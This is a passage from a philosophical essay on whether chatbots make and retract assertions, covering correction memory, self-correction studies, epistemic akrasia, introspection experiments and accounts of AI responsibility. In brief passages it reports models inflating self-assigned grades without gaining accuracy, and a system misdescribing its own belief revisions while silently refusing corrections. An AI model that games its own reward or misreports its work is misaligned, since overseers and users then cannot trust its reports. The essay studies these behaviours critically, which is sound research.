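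Cochinescu tested the rule in 120 scripted conversations with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model that correctly named 45 of 60 capitals. Each conversation ran over three sessions, and half of the corrections were false. The table leaves out corrections that agreed with what the system already held.

| What the store held | True corrections accepted | False corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
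| A different answer | 12 of 27 | 19 of 131 |
| No answer | 93 of 93 | 62 of 62 |
| Total | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 81 of 193 (42.0%) |

The totals overstate how readily the system accepts true corrections, because it accepts everything it is told on subjects about which it has stored nothing. Where it already had a belief, it rejected most of the false corrections but also more than half of the true ones. Even this modest ability to tell true corrections from false ones came mainly from the documents, which covered 34 of the 60 countries. The system's confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. One of the two estimates it used, the average probability of the words in an answer, was 0.94 for a city that was no longer its country's capital.

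Kumaran and colleagues' calculation suggests a reason to doubt any fixed threshold. If there were only two possible answers, 0.75 would be the right threshold for users who are right three times out of four, but too low for an expert and too high for someone guessing. The rule also treats a user who explains how he knows the same as one who merely insists, unless a document happens to support his claim. And it doesn't cover a reliable critic who warns that something is wrong without locating the error, a case that Agolli (2026) examines in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*

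The system's admissions resemble retractions more than most chatbots' do, since it acknowledges a change only if its log contains one. The log contained all 42 changes it acknowledged in the main test. But 31 of these acknowledgements included a printed admission of error, and in 10 of those the system had revised a stored belief but described this as taking back an answer it had never given in the conversation. When it refuses a correction, it records the refusal and tells the user nothing. Nadia answered Tom's objection by reporting the weight of the wire. If she had carried on without replying, she would have failed to defend her claim, even if she was right.

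### Where a correction goes

When a user corrects an ordinary chatbot, the correction becomes part of the text the model processes for the rest of that conversation. The network itself doesn't change, so the next user who asks the same question may well get the old answer. According to Kukla, nobody can retract a claim to one person while still treating it as in force for everyone else. A teacher has not retracted her claim that Moundou is the capital of Chad if she privately admits the mistake to one pupil but keeps teaching it to the rest of the class.

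One could reply that each conversation contains its own assertion, so a correction within that conversation fully retracts it. A doctor who has told two patients the same falsehood does have to retract it to each of them. But if she does so and then tells a third patient the same thing an hour later, she plainly still thinks she is entitled to say it, and she never really retracted it. A chatbot that accepts a correction and then repeats the claim in a later conversation has also failed to retract it, unless the later conversation has a different speaker. Whether it does depends on who or what holds the commitment.

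Some systems store corrections in a memory that outlasts the conversation. Cochinescu's, for example, gives the revised answer when someone asks again in a later session. If each user has a separate memory, however, everyone except the person who made the correction will still get the wrong answer. Even with a shared memory, a system may replace only the corrected word. When Nadia withdraws the claim that the wire is copper, she must also give up the claims that rested on it. A system that changes "copper" to "aluminium" in its records but still calculates the wire's weight from the density of copper is relying on the claim it was supposed to have given up. Users can test for this by asking about the consequences of a correction instead of repeating the original question.

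A correction can also reach the network itself through further training. *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023) studies this with small models trained on an artificial language in which every sentence gives the order of two objects. If *a* comes before *b* and *b* before *c*, then *a* comes before *c*, so one new fact can have many consequences. After their initial training, the models' beliefs were inconsistent. When the models trained further on sentences they had generated themselves, their beliefs became more coherent, and new evidence spread through those beliefs roughly as probability theory requires. Without this extra training, the models could not take in new evidence and stay coherent.

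That is closer to what Nadia does than replacing one word with another, but 200 objects in a line are much simpler than the subjects people discuss with chatbots. Engineers can also edit specific facts directly in a large model's network. Cochinescu cites Hase and colleagues, who argue that such editing has no sound basis in how a rational believer should revise her beliefs. Cochinescu prefers a separate store that people can inspect.

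Retraining a chatbot, unlike correcting it in conversation, can stop the false answer from reaching anyone new. But it does nothing for the people who already have that answer, just as the clerk's "nine" did nothing for the traveller who was expecting a train at ten. A company with records of its users' conversations could tell them, but the company, not the chatbot, would then be taking the claim back.

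## Correcting oneself

Nadia might find her mistake without Tom's help. She could recheck her arithmetic and notice a misplaced decimal point, or she could weigh the wire again. Either would count as correcting herself, but only weighing the wire again would give her new evidence about it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) draws the same distinction for language models. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer using only the question and what it has already written. With external feedback, it also gets outside information, such as an error message, a search result or a user's objection.

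An agent that runs its own code, reads the error message and fixes the bug is using external feedback, even if nobody told it to run the code. Reflection alone is a harder test, because the agent has to find the error by examining its own work.

### Rereading an answer

Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 200 school mathematics problems, review its answers and then answer again. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. Researchers had reported improvements in earlier studies, but they had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. With this method, GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5%. The model was never shown the correct answers, only stopped from revising answers that were already right, which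 suggests that the main difficulty was telling which answers needed changing.

A model can be fairly good at this and still lose by rereading. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, splits the change in accuracy into two parts:

change = (share wrong at first × recovery rate) − (share right at first × harm rate)

The recovery rate is the proportion of wrong answers that the model corrects, and the harm rate is the proportion of right answers that it changes to wrong ones. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. But it had started with 2,921 right answers and 349 wrong ones, so it corrected 122 answers and made 159 wrong.

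Some newer models improve a good deal when they review their own answers. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several tasks, including SAT, in which the model must find values that make a logical formula true. The table compares the models' accuracy on SAT and on difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions.

| Model | SAT, before → after review | Multiple-choice reasoning, before → after review |
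|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% |

A solution to a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem is hard to find but easy to check, since the model only has to put the values into the formula. This helps answer Huang and colleagues' question of why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the right answer in the first place. But many claims can't be checked just by rereading them. If a chatbot has named Moundou as the capital of Chad, rereading its answer won't help it see the mistake, and it would do better to look the capital up.

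The 2023 finding still holds for many models. Zhang tested 29 models with public weights and found that always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Zhang also trained small programs to predict, from a model's first answer, whether a revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% with constant revision and 86.0% with revision only when the program predicted it would help. In another case the program missed every gain, so the model's accuracy stayed at 56.1%, although constant revision would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory, but they suggest that a first answer can help predict whether it needs changing.

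### Training models to check their work

Engineers can also train a model to correct itself. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started with a Gemini model whose accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% on its second attempt. Training it on examples of successful corrections helped little, because the model either kept changing right answers to wrong ones or learned to change almost nothing. This was partly because the mistakes in the examples differed from the ones it now made. They then had the model practise on its own mistakes and rewarded it for improving between its first and second attempts. Afterwards, the second attempt raised accuracy by 4.4 points, and the share of problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%.

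A model can start checking its work without being rewarded for checking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct final answers and a fixed layout. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its written reasoning grew longer, with more checking and changes of approach, and the word "wait" suddenly became common during training. In one solution the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the start of the problem. But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the model already produced such passages before this training, and that R1-Zero's responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

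Most of this checking changes nothing. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what eight models trained to reason at length wrote after first reaching an answer. Over 90% of these reflections confirmed the answer the model already had, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reflections took up 17% to 48% of the text and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. These figures leave out mistakes the models caught before their first answer, and there may be many of those. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' unfinished reasoning and found that the models often corrected them.

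Whether a model corrects an error can depend on whose error it appears to be. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave 14 models identical errors, such as "the answer is 3" to the question of what 1 + 1 is, sometimes in the user's message and sometimes as the beginning of the model's own reply. A model's "blind spot" is the proportion by which its accuracy falls when the error is its own rather than the user's. A fall from 80% to 28%, for example, would be a blind spot of 65%. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error cut this by 89.3%, so the models were able to correct most of these errors but didn't do so without the added word. Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning on polished answers, which almost never contain a correction.

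However, planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. When Tsui took models' real mistakes and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. None of the 14 models had been trained to reason at length, and the best models of late 2026 may do far better.

### A warning that finds no error

Sometimes a system has good reason to think that its reasoning is faulty but can't find the fault. Agolli gives the example of an agent that examines a widely used software library and concludes that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. The agent's reasoning is sound. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns, without being able to point to any error, that investigations like this one usually turn out to be defective. The warning is misleading here, but the agent can't know that.

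The library's source code is first-order evidence, since it bears directly on whether the function is safe. The warning is higher-order evidence, since it bears on whether the agent reasoned well about the function. Suppose the agent, in its self-assessment, accepts the warning and judges its conclusion unjustified, but keeps the conclusion anyway. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that one isn't justified in believing it.

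It seems obvious that the agent should drop the conclusion. An engineer could build this response into the system as what Agolli calls a veto, a rule that withdraws every conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. But even if it is irrational to combine the belief with the adverse judgment, it doesn't follow that the belief is the one to give up. Agolli describes three views of what the agent should do:

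- **Defeat.** The warning destroys the justification that the source code provided, so the agent should give up its conclusion.
- **Right reason.** Michael Titelbaum holds that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. The source code does support the conclusion, so the agent should give up the judgment that it doesn't.
- **Level-splitting.** The source code can go on justifying the conclusion while the warning justifies the adverse judgment, so the agent may rationally keep both.

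Defenders of the defeat view object that level-splitting makes it too easy to dismiss criticism. Someone who believes that a function is unsafe, and also that her evidence doesn't support this, could infer that her evidence is misleading in this case. She could then dismiss any warning about her reasoning by citing the conclusion that the warning cast doubt on.

The veto has a better defence that doesn't depend on any of these views. If an agent can't tell which warnings are misleading, it must either heed them all or ignore them all, and when most warnings are right it does better to heed them. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, a leading defender of level-splitting, uses this reasoning to argue that people who ignore such warnings are open to criticism even when their beliefs remain justified. It would be better still to heed only the accurate warnings, but she thinks people can't normally do this,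 because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to detect.

Agolli replies that an artificial agent might be able to be sensitive to errors that its self-assessment missed. The process that decides whether to keep a conclusion could use a signal of reasoning quality that the self-assessment can't access.

### A thousand warned conclusions

His example has 1,000 conclusions that have each received a warning. Of these, 100 are well-founded, because the reasoning behind them was sound, and the other 900 are ill-founded. Keeping a well-founded conclusion scores 1, keeping an ill-founded one scores −1 and dropping a conclusion scores 0. An agent that drops everything scores 0, and an agent that keeps everything scores 100 − 900 = −800. If these are the only two options, the veto is the better policy.

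Now suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present for 95% of the well-founded conclusions and 5% of the ill-founded ones. If it keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 well-founded and 45 ill-founded ones, and scores +50. Its self-assessment has no access to the signal and approves a conclusion only if a separate, imperfect check on the reasoning gives a favourable result.

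| Signal | Separate check | Well-founded | Ill-founded | Agent | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Not favourable | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Drops | Approves |
| Absent | Not favourable | 3 | 836 | Drops | Rejects |

The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, since it approves 40 that are well-founded and rejects 880 that are ill-founded. Most of these 920 are the ill-founded conclusions in the last row, 836 in all, which the agent would have dropped anyway. The veto affects only the 101 conclusions that the agent keeps and the self-assessment rejects. Of these, 57 are well-founded, so the self-assessment is wrong about most of them. If an engineer adds the veto, the agent keeps only the 39 conclusions in the first row, and its score falls from 50 to 37.

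The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on counting both kinds of outcome equally, as Agolli acknowledges. Suppose that keeping an ill-founded conclusion loses 2 points. The agent that follows its signal then scores 95 − 90 = 5, while the agent with the veto scores 38 − 2 = 36. The veto is the better policy whenever a bad conclusion loses more than about 1.3 times what a good one gains (57 divided by 44). The penalty might well be that large for a false accusation of fraud, but perhaps not for a false alarm about a software library.

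Agolli's more general point, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that a conflict between an agent's conclusion and its self-assessment doesn't by itself show which is mistaken. He describes an auditing agent that concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, because two entries in the company's ledger have the same identifier. The identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, so the conclusion has no support. The agent's self-assessment correctly rejects it, but the agent keeps it anyway. From the outside, this conflict looks the same as the one about the software library, yet here the agent should give up its conclusion.

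For the same reason, engineers can't safely reward an agent whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree. The agent might learn to approve whatever it concludes instead of learning to reason better. Agolli cites an experiment by Africa and Ting in which models' rewards depended on the grades they gave their own work, and the grades rose without a matching rise in accuracy. He proposes that a self-assessment should be able to prompt further scrutiny of a conclusion, but should be able to remove it only if there is evidence that this improves the agent's judgment in cases where the two disagree.

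### What a model contains and what it can report

Whether real systems resemble Agolli's agent depends on what information they contain, what they use when they keep or drop a conclusion, and what they can draw on when they assess themselves. For the first, he relies on *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, in which Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was right from its internal states at the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.85 at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is guessing), while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. The model sometimes gave a wrong answer consistently even though its internal states could be used to identify the right one.

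The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because researchers had trained it on answers already marked right or wrong, while the model judged its answers without such training. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that adjusting the confidence scores to fit known results largely removed the probes' advantage over measures based on a model's output. After the adjustment, the best probe had an error score of 0.184 and the best output-based measure 0.187. Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one kind of task did poorly on others, so a model may have several task-specific signals of error rather than a general one.

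Kumaran and colleagues' work on contrary advice suggests that models use such information, since a model's confidence predicted whether it changed its answer. It is less clear that self-assessment lacks access to it. Agolli cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which models' stated confidence did not guide their decisions to abstain. *Not One Belief*, however, describes a study in which stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would keep its answer than of whether the answer was right. If that is typical, a model's reports and decisions draw on much the same information, and Agolli's agent would be unusual.

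Self-assessment would also be limited if models could tell little about their own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic by injecting a concept into a model and asking whether it noticed anything. To inject the idea of capital letters, he recorded the activations that text in capitals produced, subtracted those for ordinary text, and added the difference to the model's activations during a conversation. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It did so before the injection had shaped its reply, so it could not have inferred this from its own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and location in the network.

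In another experiment, which bears more directly on assertion, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of the conversation and then asked about it. Claude said the word was an accident. But Claude was easily fooled into accepting the word as intended when he also planted the concept of bread in its activations from before the word appeared. So it seems to have consulted its earlier internal states to decide whether the word was its own, which a speaker would need to do to tell her own claims from words that someone else had attributed to her.

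Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the first experiment shows less than it seems to. They tried to make models focus on a concept by changing only the prompt, not the activations. Four models with public weights often reported an injection, even after the researchers had explained how an injection differs from a prompt. The models may therefore have detected something unusual without detecting anything about their own states. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly found that Qwen and Llama models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. However, *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that signs of detection appear in a network's middle layers and weaken before the output, so a model may detect more than it reports.

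Agolli doesn't claim that any current system fits his example. The probes he cites track whether an answer is correct, but he needs a signal that tracks whether the reasoning was sound, and a model can reach a true answer by bad reasoning. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) comes closer. Its probes could detect when a model's computation was working from corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence mostly reflected whether the output looked plausible. But good reasoning from bad input still counts as sound in Agolli's sense. Nobody has shown that a signal of soundness guides what a model keeps after a credible warning while staying hidden from the model's self-assessment.

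The signal would also have to be very good. An on-off signal that scored 0.85, like Orgad and colleagues' probe, might be present for 85% of the well-founded conclusions and 15% of the ill-founded ones. An agent that followed it would keep 85 good conclusions and 135 bad ones, for a score of −50. It would do better to drop everything. With a graded signal, it might score above zero by keeping only the conclusions with the strongest readings.

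If a system did fit the example, the best repair would be to give its self-assessment the missing information. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which researchers used a probe to score a model's answers and then trained the model to state those scores as its confidence. This made the model's stated confidence much more accurate, but neither the probe nor the retrained model could detect the wrong answers that a model gave every time.

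### Asserting what one judges unjustified

"The function can be exploited, but I'm not justified in believing that it can" sounds nearly as odd as Moore's sentence about the rain. It could still be true, and its first half could satisfy the justification norm, since a speaker can have good enough grounds without thinking that she has them. A student who has proved a theorem but wrongly believes that her proof is worthless has excellent grounds for asserting the theorem. If level-splitters are right, the agent with the misleading warning is in the same position as the student. In DeRose's terms, its claim would be primarily proper, because the claim meets the norm, but not secondarily proper, because the agent has good reason to think that the claim doesn't meet it. If the defeat view is right, the warning has removed the agent's grounds, and the claim is neither primarily nor secondarily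 proper.

An agent can reasonably keep a conclusion without being entitled to assert it. Only 56% of the 101 disputed conclusions in Agolli's example are well-founded. He allows that this may be too low for outright belief, and it is surely too low for an unqualified assertion, since people who relied on the agent's word would be wrong 44 times in 101. Dropping the conclusions would also be a mistake, because 57 real faults would go unreported.

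Agolli's solution is to check the disputed conclusions before reporting them. Suppose each check deducts 0.2 points and always shows whether the reasoning was sound, and that reporting a conclusion receives the same score as keeping it.

| What the agent does with the 101 disputed conclusions | Score |
|---|---|
| Withholds them all | 0 |
| Reports them all unchecked | 57 − 44 = 13 |
| Checks them all and reports the well-founded ones | 57 − (0.2 × 101) = 36.8 |

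The self-assessment helps identify which conclusions to check, even though it is usually wrong when it rejects one the agent has kept. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 that the self-assessment rejects are ill-founded, compared with only 1 of the 39 it approves. Agolli's argument for checking also holds when a false report loses 2 points, a change in scoring that defeats his case against the veto. Under that scoring, reporting all 101 rejected conclusions unchecked scores −31, while checking them first still scores 36.8. Checking scores higher than withholding as long as each check deducts less than about 0.56 points.

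An agent that can't carry out the check itself can flag the claim so that others can. It might tell the library's maintainers that the function appears to be open to attack, that a reliable evaluator has warned that investigations like this one are usually faulty, and that it hasn't found a fault in this one. It would be asserting what it found and what the evaluator said, but only conjecturing that the function is unsafe. The maintainers could fairly ask why it suspects the function, but they couldn't complain that it had told them the function was unsafe. If it withdrew the claim instead, it would give them no reason to check the function.

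Flagging leaves the checking to the maintainers, who would have to look into 101 reports to find 57 real faults. It also works only if the agent flags some claims and not others. A chatbot that adds "please verify this" to every answer does not help its users decide which answers to verify.

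## Responsibility and sanctions

Butlin and Viebahn think that a machine can make assertions only if it is sanctionable, meaning that those it deals with can make it worse off for breaking the norms of assertion. One possible sanction is a loss of trust, since maintainers who looked into 101 reports and found 44 of them groundless would be slower to open the next batch. This would penalize a security researcher who had sent the reports, because she needs people to listen to her, but it is less clear that an artificial agent would lose anything.

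### Something to lose

As Williams and Bayne set out this condition, it has three parts:

1. Others keep track of the speaker's credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots meet the first part, since users and researchers track their accuracy and consistency. Butlin and Viebahn think some chatbots may also meet the second, because fine-tuning on people's ratings changes a model according to how credible the raters find it. This is generous, because the raters who shape a model are mostly not the people who later rely on it, and a user who quietly stops trusting a chatbot has no effect on it.

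They deny that chatbots meet the third part. Writing about LaMDA, an early Google language model, and a similar system, they argue that "such systems do not have interests of their own", so nothing can be good or bad for these systems. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about some feature of itself or its surroundings, to have interests.

They include the third part because of the example of a thermometer with a feedback button. Users press the button when a reading is wrong, and after a certain number of presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, but it is implausible that it asserts anything or that anyone can sanction it.

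Williams and Bayne agree that the thermometer doesn't seem to assert anything, but they explain this differently. It can't defend or explain its readings, it has nothing like beliefs or understanding, and it never switches from stating facts to joking or asking questions. Any of these gaps could be the reason. A better test would add the missing abilities but still give the thermometer no interests, and Williams and Bayne think it would then be less obvious that it fails to assert. They are right that the original thermometer lacks too much for the example to show that interests are what matters. This weakens the support for the third part but doesn't show that it is false.

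A person who doesn't care about his reputation is a possible counterexample to the condition. Suppose Otto lives alone in the hills and is indifferent to what anyone thinks of him. A walker asks whether the bridge ahead is safe, and Otto says that it is. He has plainly made an assertion, and if the bridge fell down a year ago, the walker can fairly blame him. Browning and LeCun's *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms* suggests that even the most shameless people care enough about their reputations to claim to be truthful. But the condition is in trouble even if someone like Otto is merely possible. Butlin and Viebahn could give a better answer: losing credibility is bad for Otto whether or not he minds, because people may not come to help when he shouts that his house is on fire.

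If Otto will die before morning, a bad reputation can't hurt him even in that way, yet he can still tell the walker about the bridge. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he is the kind of being others can sanction, even if they have no time left to do so. That seems reasonable, but the condition then depends less on social pressure than on whether a speaker has interests at all.

| | Others track its credibility | It is sensitive to this | Losing credibility is bad for it |
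|---|---|---|---|
| Geography teacher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Otto | Yes | Hardly | Yes, though he doesn't mind |
| Toddler | Loosely | Somewhat, by learning from correction | Not in any robust sense |
| Recalibrating thermometer | Yes | Yes, through the button | No |
| Chatbot fine-tuned on ratings | Yes | Perhaps, during training | No, according to Butlin and Viebahn |

Williams and Bayne base their reply on the toddler's row. Adults trust what children tell them more as the children get older, and a child can learn from hearing "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros". The mistake doesn't make her worse off, but nobody would treat her remark like a thermometer reading. Williams and Bayne conclude that meeting part of the condition brings a machine closer to being an asserter. A chatbot that people judge by the norms of assertion, and that responds suitably to correction, is closer than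 a machine with neither feature.

Agents may come nearer to the third part than chatbots do. Suppose an agent sells second-hand books for a dealer, and buyers rate the accuracy of its descriptions. If its ratings fall, it sells fewer books, so losing credibility frustrates its goal of selling books. But a chess program has the goal of winning, and few people think losing is bad for the program. Poor ratings most obviously harm the dealer. Whether they also harm the agent depends on what it takes to have interests, and Butlin and Viebahn give no full account of that.

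### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, also deny that machines assert, and they draw a conclusion about the people who rely on them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Asserting something is an action, and whoever does it must answer for it.
2. Only something that people can hold morally responsible can answer for what it does.
3. Nobody can hold a machine morally responsible.
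4. So machines do not assert anything.
5. A statement that nobody answers for is no reason to believe what it states.
6. So a machine's output justifies a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm that neither it nor any person can fairly be held responsible for. Sparrow and Flenady argue that testimony has a similar gap, because somebody has to vouch for the machine's output but the people available may have no way to check it.

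The first premise comes from Brandom, as does the example used to illustrate it, in which a two-year-old walks into a room and announces, "The house is on fire." She doesn't grab her favourite toy and run, and has no idea that she should, so she can't really mean what she says. Anyone who holds the commitment view can accept this premise.

The second is more doubtful. Answering for a claim usually means giving reasons for it or withdrawing it. Moral responsibility, as Sparrow and Flenady understand it, applies only to someone we can sensibly think of as feeling remorse and deserving punishment. They link the two by pointing out that people feel ashamed of missing an obvious detail and that professions punish serious errors of judgment. But a man incapable of remorse can still say how he knows that the bridge is safe, and other people will still hold him to his claim. If he can make assertions,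 a machine's lack of remorse doesn't show that it can't make them.

Sparrow and Flenady support the third premise with an argument inspired by Wittgenstein. People use faces and voices to tell remorse from mere annoyance at being caught. Something that resembles a filing cabinet has neither, so nothing would distinguish its feeling remorse from its pretending to. This argument ties responsibility very closely to having a certain kind of body. Yet a paralysed woman who can move only one eyelid can spell out an apology and mean it. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that people understand her apology because they know what remorse looks like in other human beings. That reply is harder to extend to companies, which have no faces, although they consist of people who do.

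Sparrow and Flenady say their larger argument needs only the conclusion that machines can't be full moral agents, whatever the reason, and they quote several philosophers who accept that conclusion. However, Hakli and Mäkelä, whom they quote first, say only that "present-day robots and AI agents" are not fit to bear moral responsibility. That claim is enough to raise doubts about today's chatbots, but not about every possible machine.

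The fifth premise seems to conflict with how people use instruments. A clock is not accountable for anything, yet people learn the time from it. Sparrow and Flenady reply that somebody, such as the maker or a regulator, has nearly always vouched for an instrument, and that we are really relying on them. That is often true. But suppose a hiker finds an unmarked compass on a beach, checks it against the Pole Star on thirty clear nights, and finds it right every time. On the next night, which is cloudy, she has good reason to believe that it points north, although nobody has vouched for it to her.

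They would say that she has taken responsibility for relying on it. She has, but so has a farmer who expects rain because he sees dark clouds. If relying on something counts as accepting responsibility for it, the argument's conclusion is only that people answer for their own beliefs. Reliability can justify a belief, so the claim that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless someone vouches for them is too strong. Brandom himself allows that a listener can infer from a well-trained parrot's squawk that something red is nearby.

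The listener can't leave the parrot to defend the claim. Almotahari quotes a similar distinction from the philosopher Edward Craig, between a person telling me something and my being able to tell something by observing him. That is why Tom could leave Nadia to defend her claim about the wire but would have to defend a chatbot's claim himself. "The machine said so" may excuse a mistake, but it doesn't justify a claim unless there is reason to trust the machine on that kind of question. The hiker has such a reason, because her compass does only one thing and she has tested it thirty times. But chatbot users often ask kinds of questions they have never seen a chatbot answer.

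Sparrow and Flenady also hold that a chatbot's outputs have no conceptual content, partly because its grasp of words does not extend to action. ChatGPT, they argue, could report that red things are coloured but could not stop when a light turned red. Agents have weakened this point. An agent that reports a failing test can go on to repair the code, showing the kind of fit between words and actions that the two-year-old lacked. Sparrow and Flenady can still say that nobody could hold the agent responsible if it did nothing, but then their claim about content depends on their disputed claims about responsibility.

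The account of vouching is useful even if machines can assert. On this account, a community decides who may vouch for a machine and can revise its decisions over time, much as later courts can overturn earlier rulings in common law. A voucher normally needs some way to tell whether the machine is working properly. She also needs standing among her peers, such as from membership of a profession or a record of sound judgment. She does not always need to explain how the machine works. Reliability is not always enough, because a minority that the police have long treated unfairly can object to arrests based on a computer's predictions even if the system is working as its designers intended.

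Courts already treat lawyers as vouching for the citations they file. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach* discusses Johnson v. Dunn, an American case in which invented citations in legal filings led to broad penalties, and asks whether courts' reactions to such errors have been out of proportion to the harm. Holding lawyers responsible is fair in principle, because a lawyer can look up a case before she cites it. A doctor who uses a program to read scans may have no comparable way to check its output, and blaming her for its mistakes would be a clear case of the testimony gap.

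### What a speaker owes her hearer

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that conversation produces a more personal kind of gap. A friend who tells Tom that a film starts at eight when it starts at six owes him in particular an apology or an excuse, whereas a drunk driver is accountable to the whole community as well as to his victims. When a chatbot gives Tom the wrong time, it seems that he is owed an apology or an excuse but that nobody owes him one.

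Löhr accepts that the company behind a chatbot sometimes owes the user an apology for the chatbot's mistake. If a customer orders chocolate through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and receives socks, Amazon owes him an apology, because Alexa was only passing on his order. But Löhr also imagines an Alexa 2.0, which comes with a manual explaining that it will need about a year to learn its owner's habits. The owner tells it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong. Amazon delivered the device it had promised, one that would make mistakes while it learned, and nobody at the company controlled or could have predicted this particular mistake.

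Löhr concludes that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to cover chatbots or deny that they speak, which he thinks would leave us with no language for what they do. He prefers the first option. But the second is less of a problem than he suggests. People say that a clock "says" noon without supposing that it owes them anything, and they can describe a chatbot as printing the wrong time. The manual doesn't settle what Amazon owes either. A restaurant that warns customers that its cook is a trainee may still owe something to a diner who gets a burnt meal.

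The idea of owing something to one person also fits promises better than assertions. If Tom promises to mow Nadia's lawn and doesn't, it is mainly Nadia who has the right to complain. But anyone who overhears a railway clerk giving a traveller the wrong time can object, because the clerk presents what he asserts as correct for everyone.

If we held chatbots responsible, we would also have to explain how they could discharge that responsibility. Löhr's Alexa replies, "I apologize!" when its owner complains about a mistake. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, note that people apologise to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust. They argue that chatbots produce apologetic words because people do, and that there is reason to doubt that chatbots are the kind of agent that can apologise. If that doubt is correct, a chatbot could owe Tom an apology but be unable to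 give one.

Almotahari's argument concerns what hearers owe cooperative speakers. He calls the respect that such speakers have for their partners discursive respect, and defines it as a disposition to take a partner's goal in the conversation properly into account and act accordingly. Someone who benefits from this respect without returning it is "mooching", so if a chatbot had it for its users, the users would owe the chatbot the same respect. To test whether they do, Almotahari compares two ways of ending a conversation. Someone who walks away while a colleague is mid-sentence owes her an explanation or an apology, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is still printing its answer owes it nothing.

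He infers that chatbots lack discursive respect and so can't be cooperative speakers. Since he takes assertion to require the ability to pass on knowledge cooperatively, he concludes that present language models can't assert. He compares some users' feeling that they ought to be polite to chatbots with the unease players feel when a video game rewards cruelty to a virtual dog, though they know no dog is suffering.

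Most people would probably agree that closing the browser tab while a chatbot is answering does not wrong it. But this may show only that nobody can wrong a chatbot, whether or not it takes its user's goal into account. A librarian might be devoted to answering her visitors' questions even though nothing could hurt, offend or inconvenience her. A visitor who walked off while she was speaking probably would not wrong her, although she had taken his goal into account as well as anybody could.

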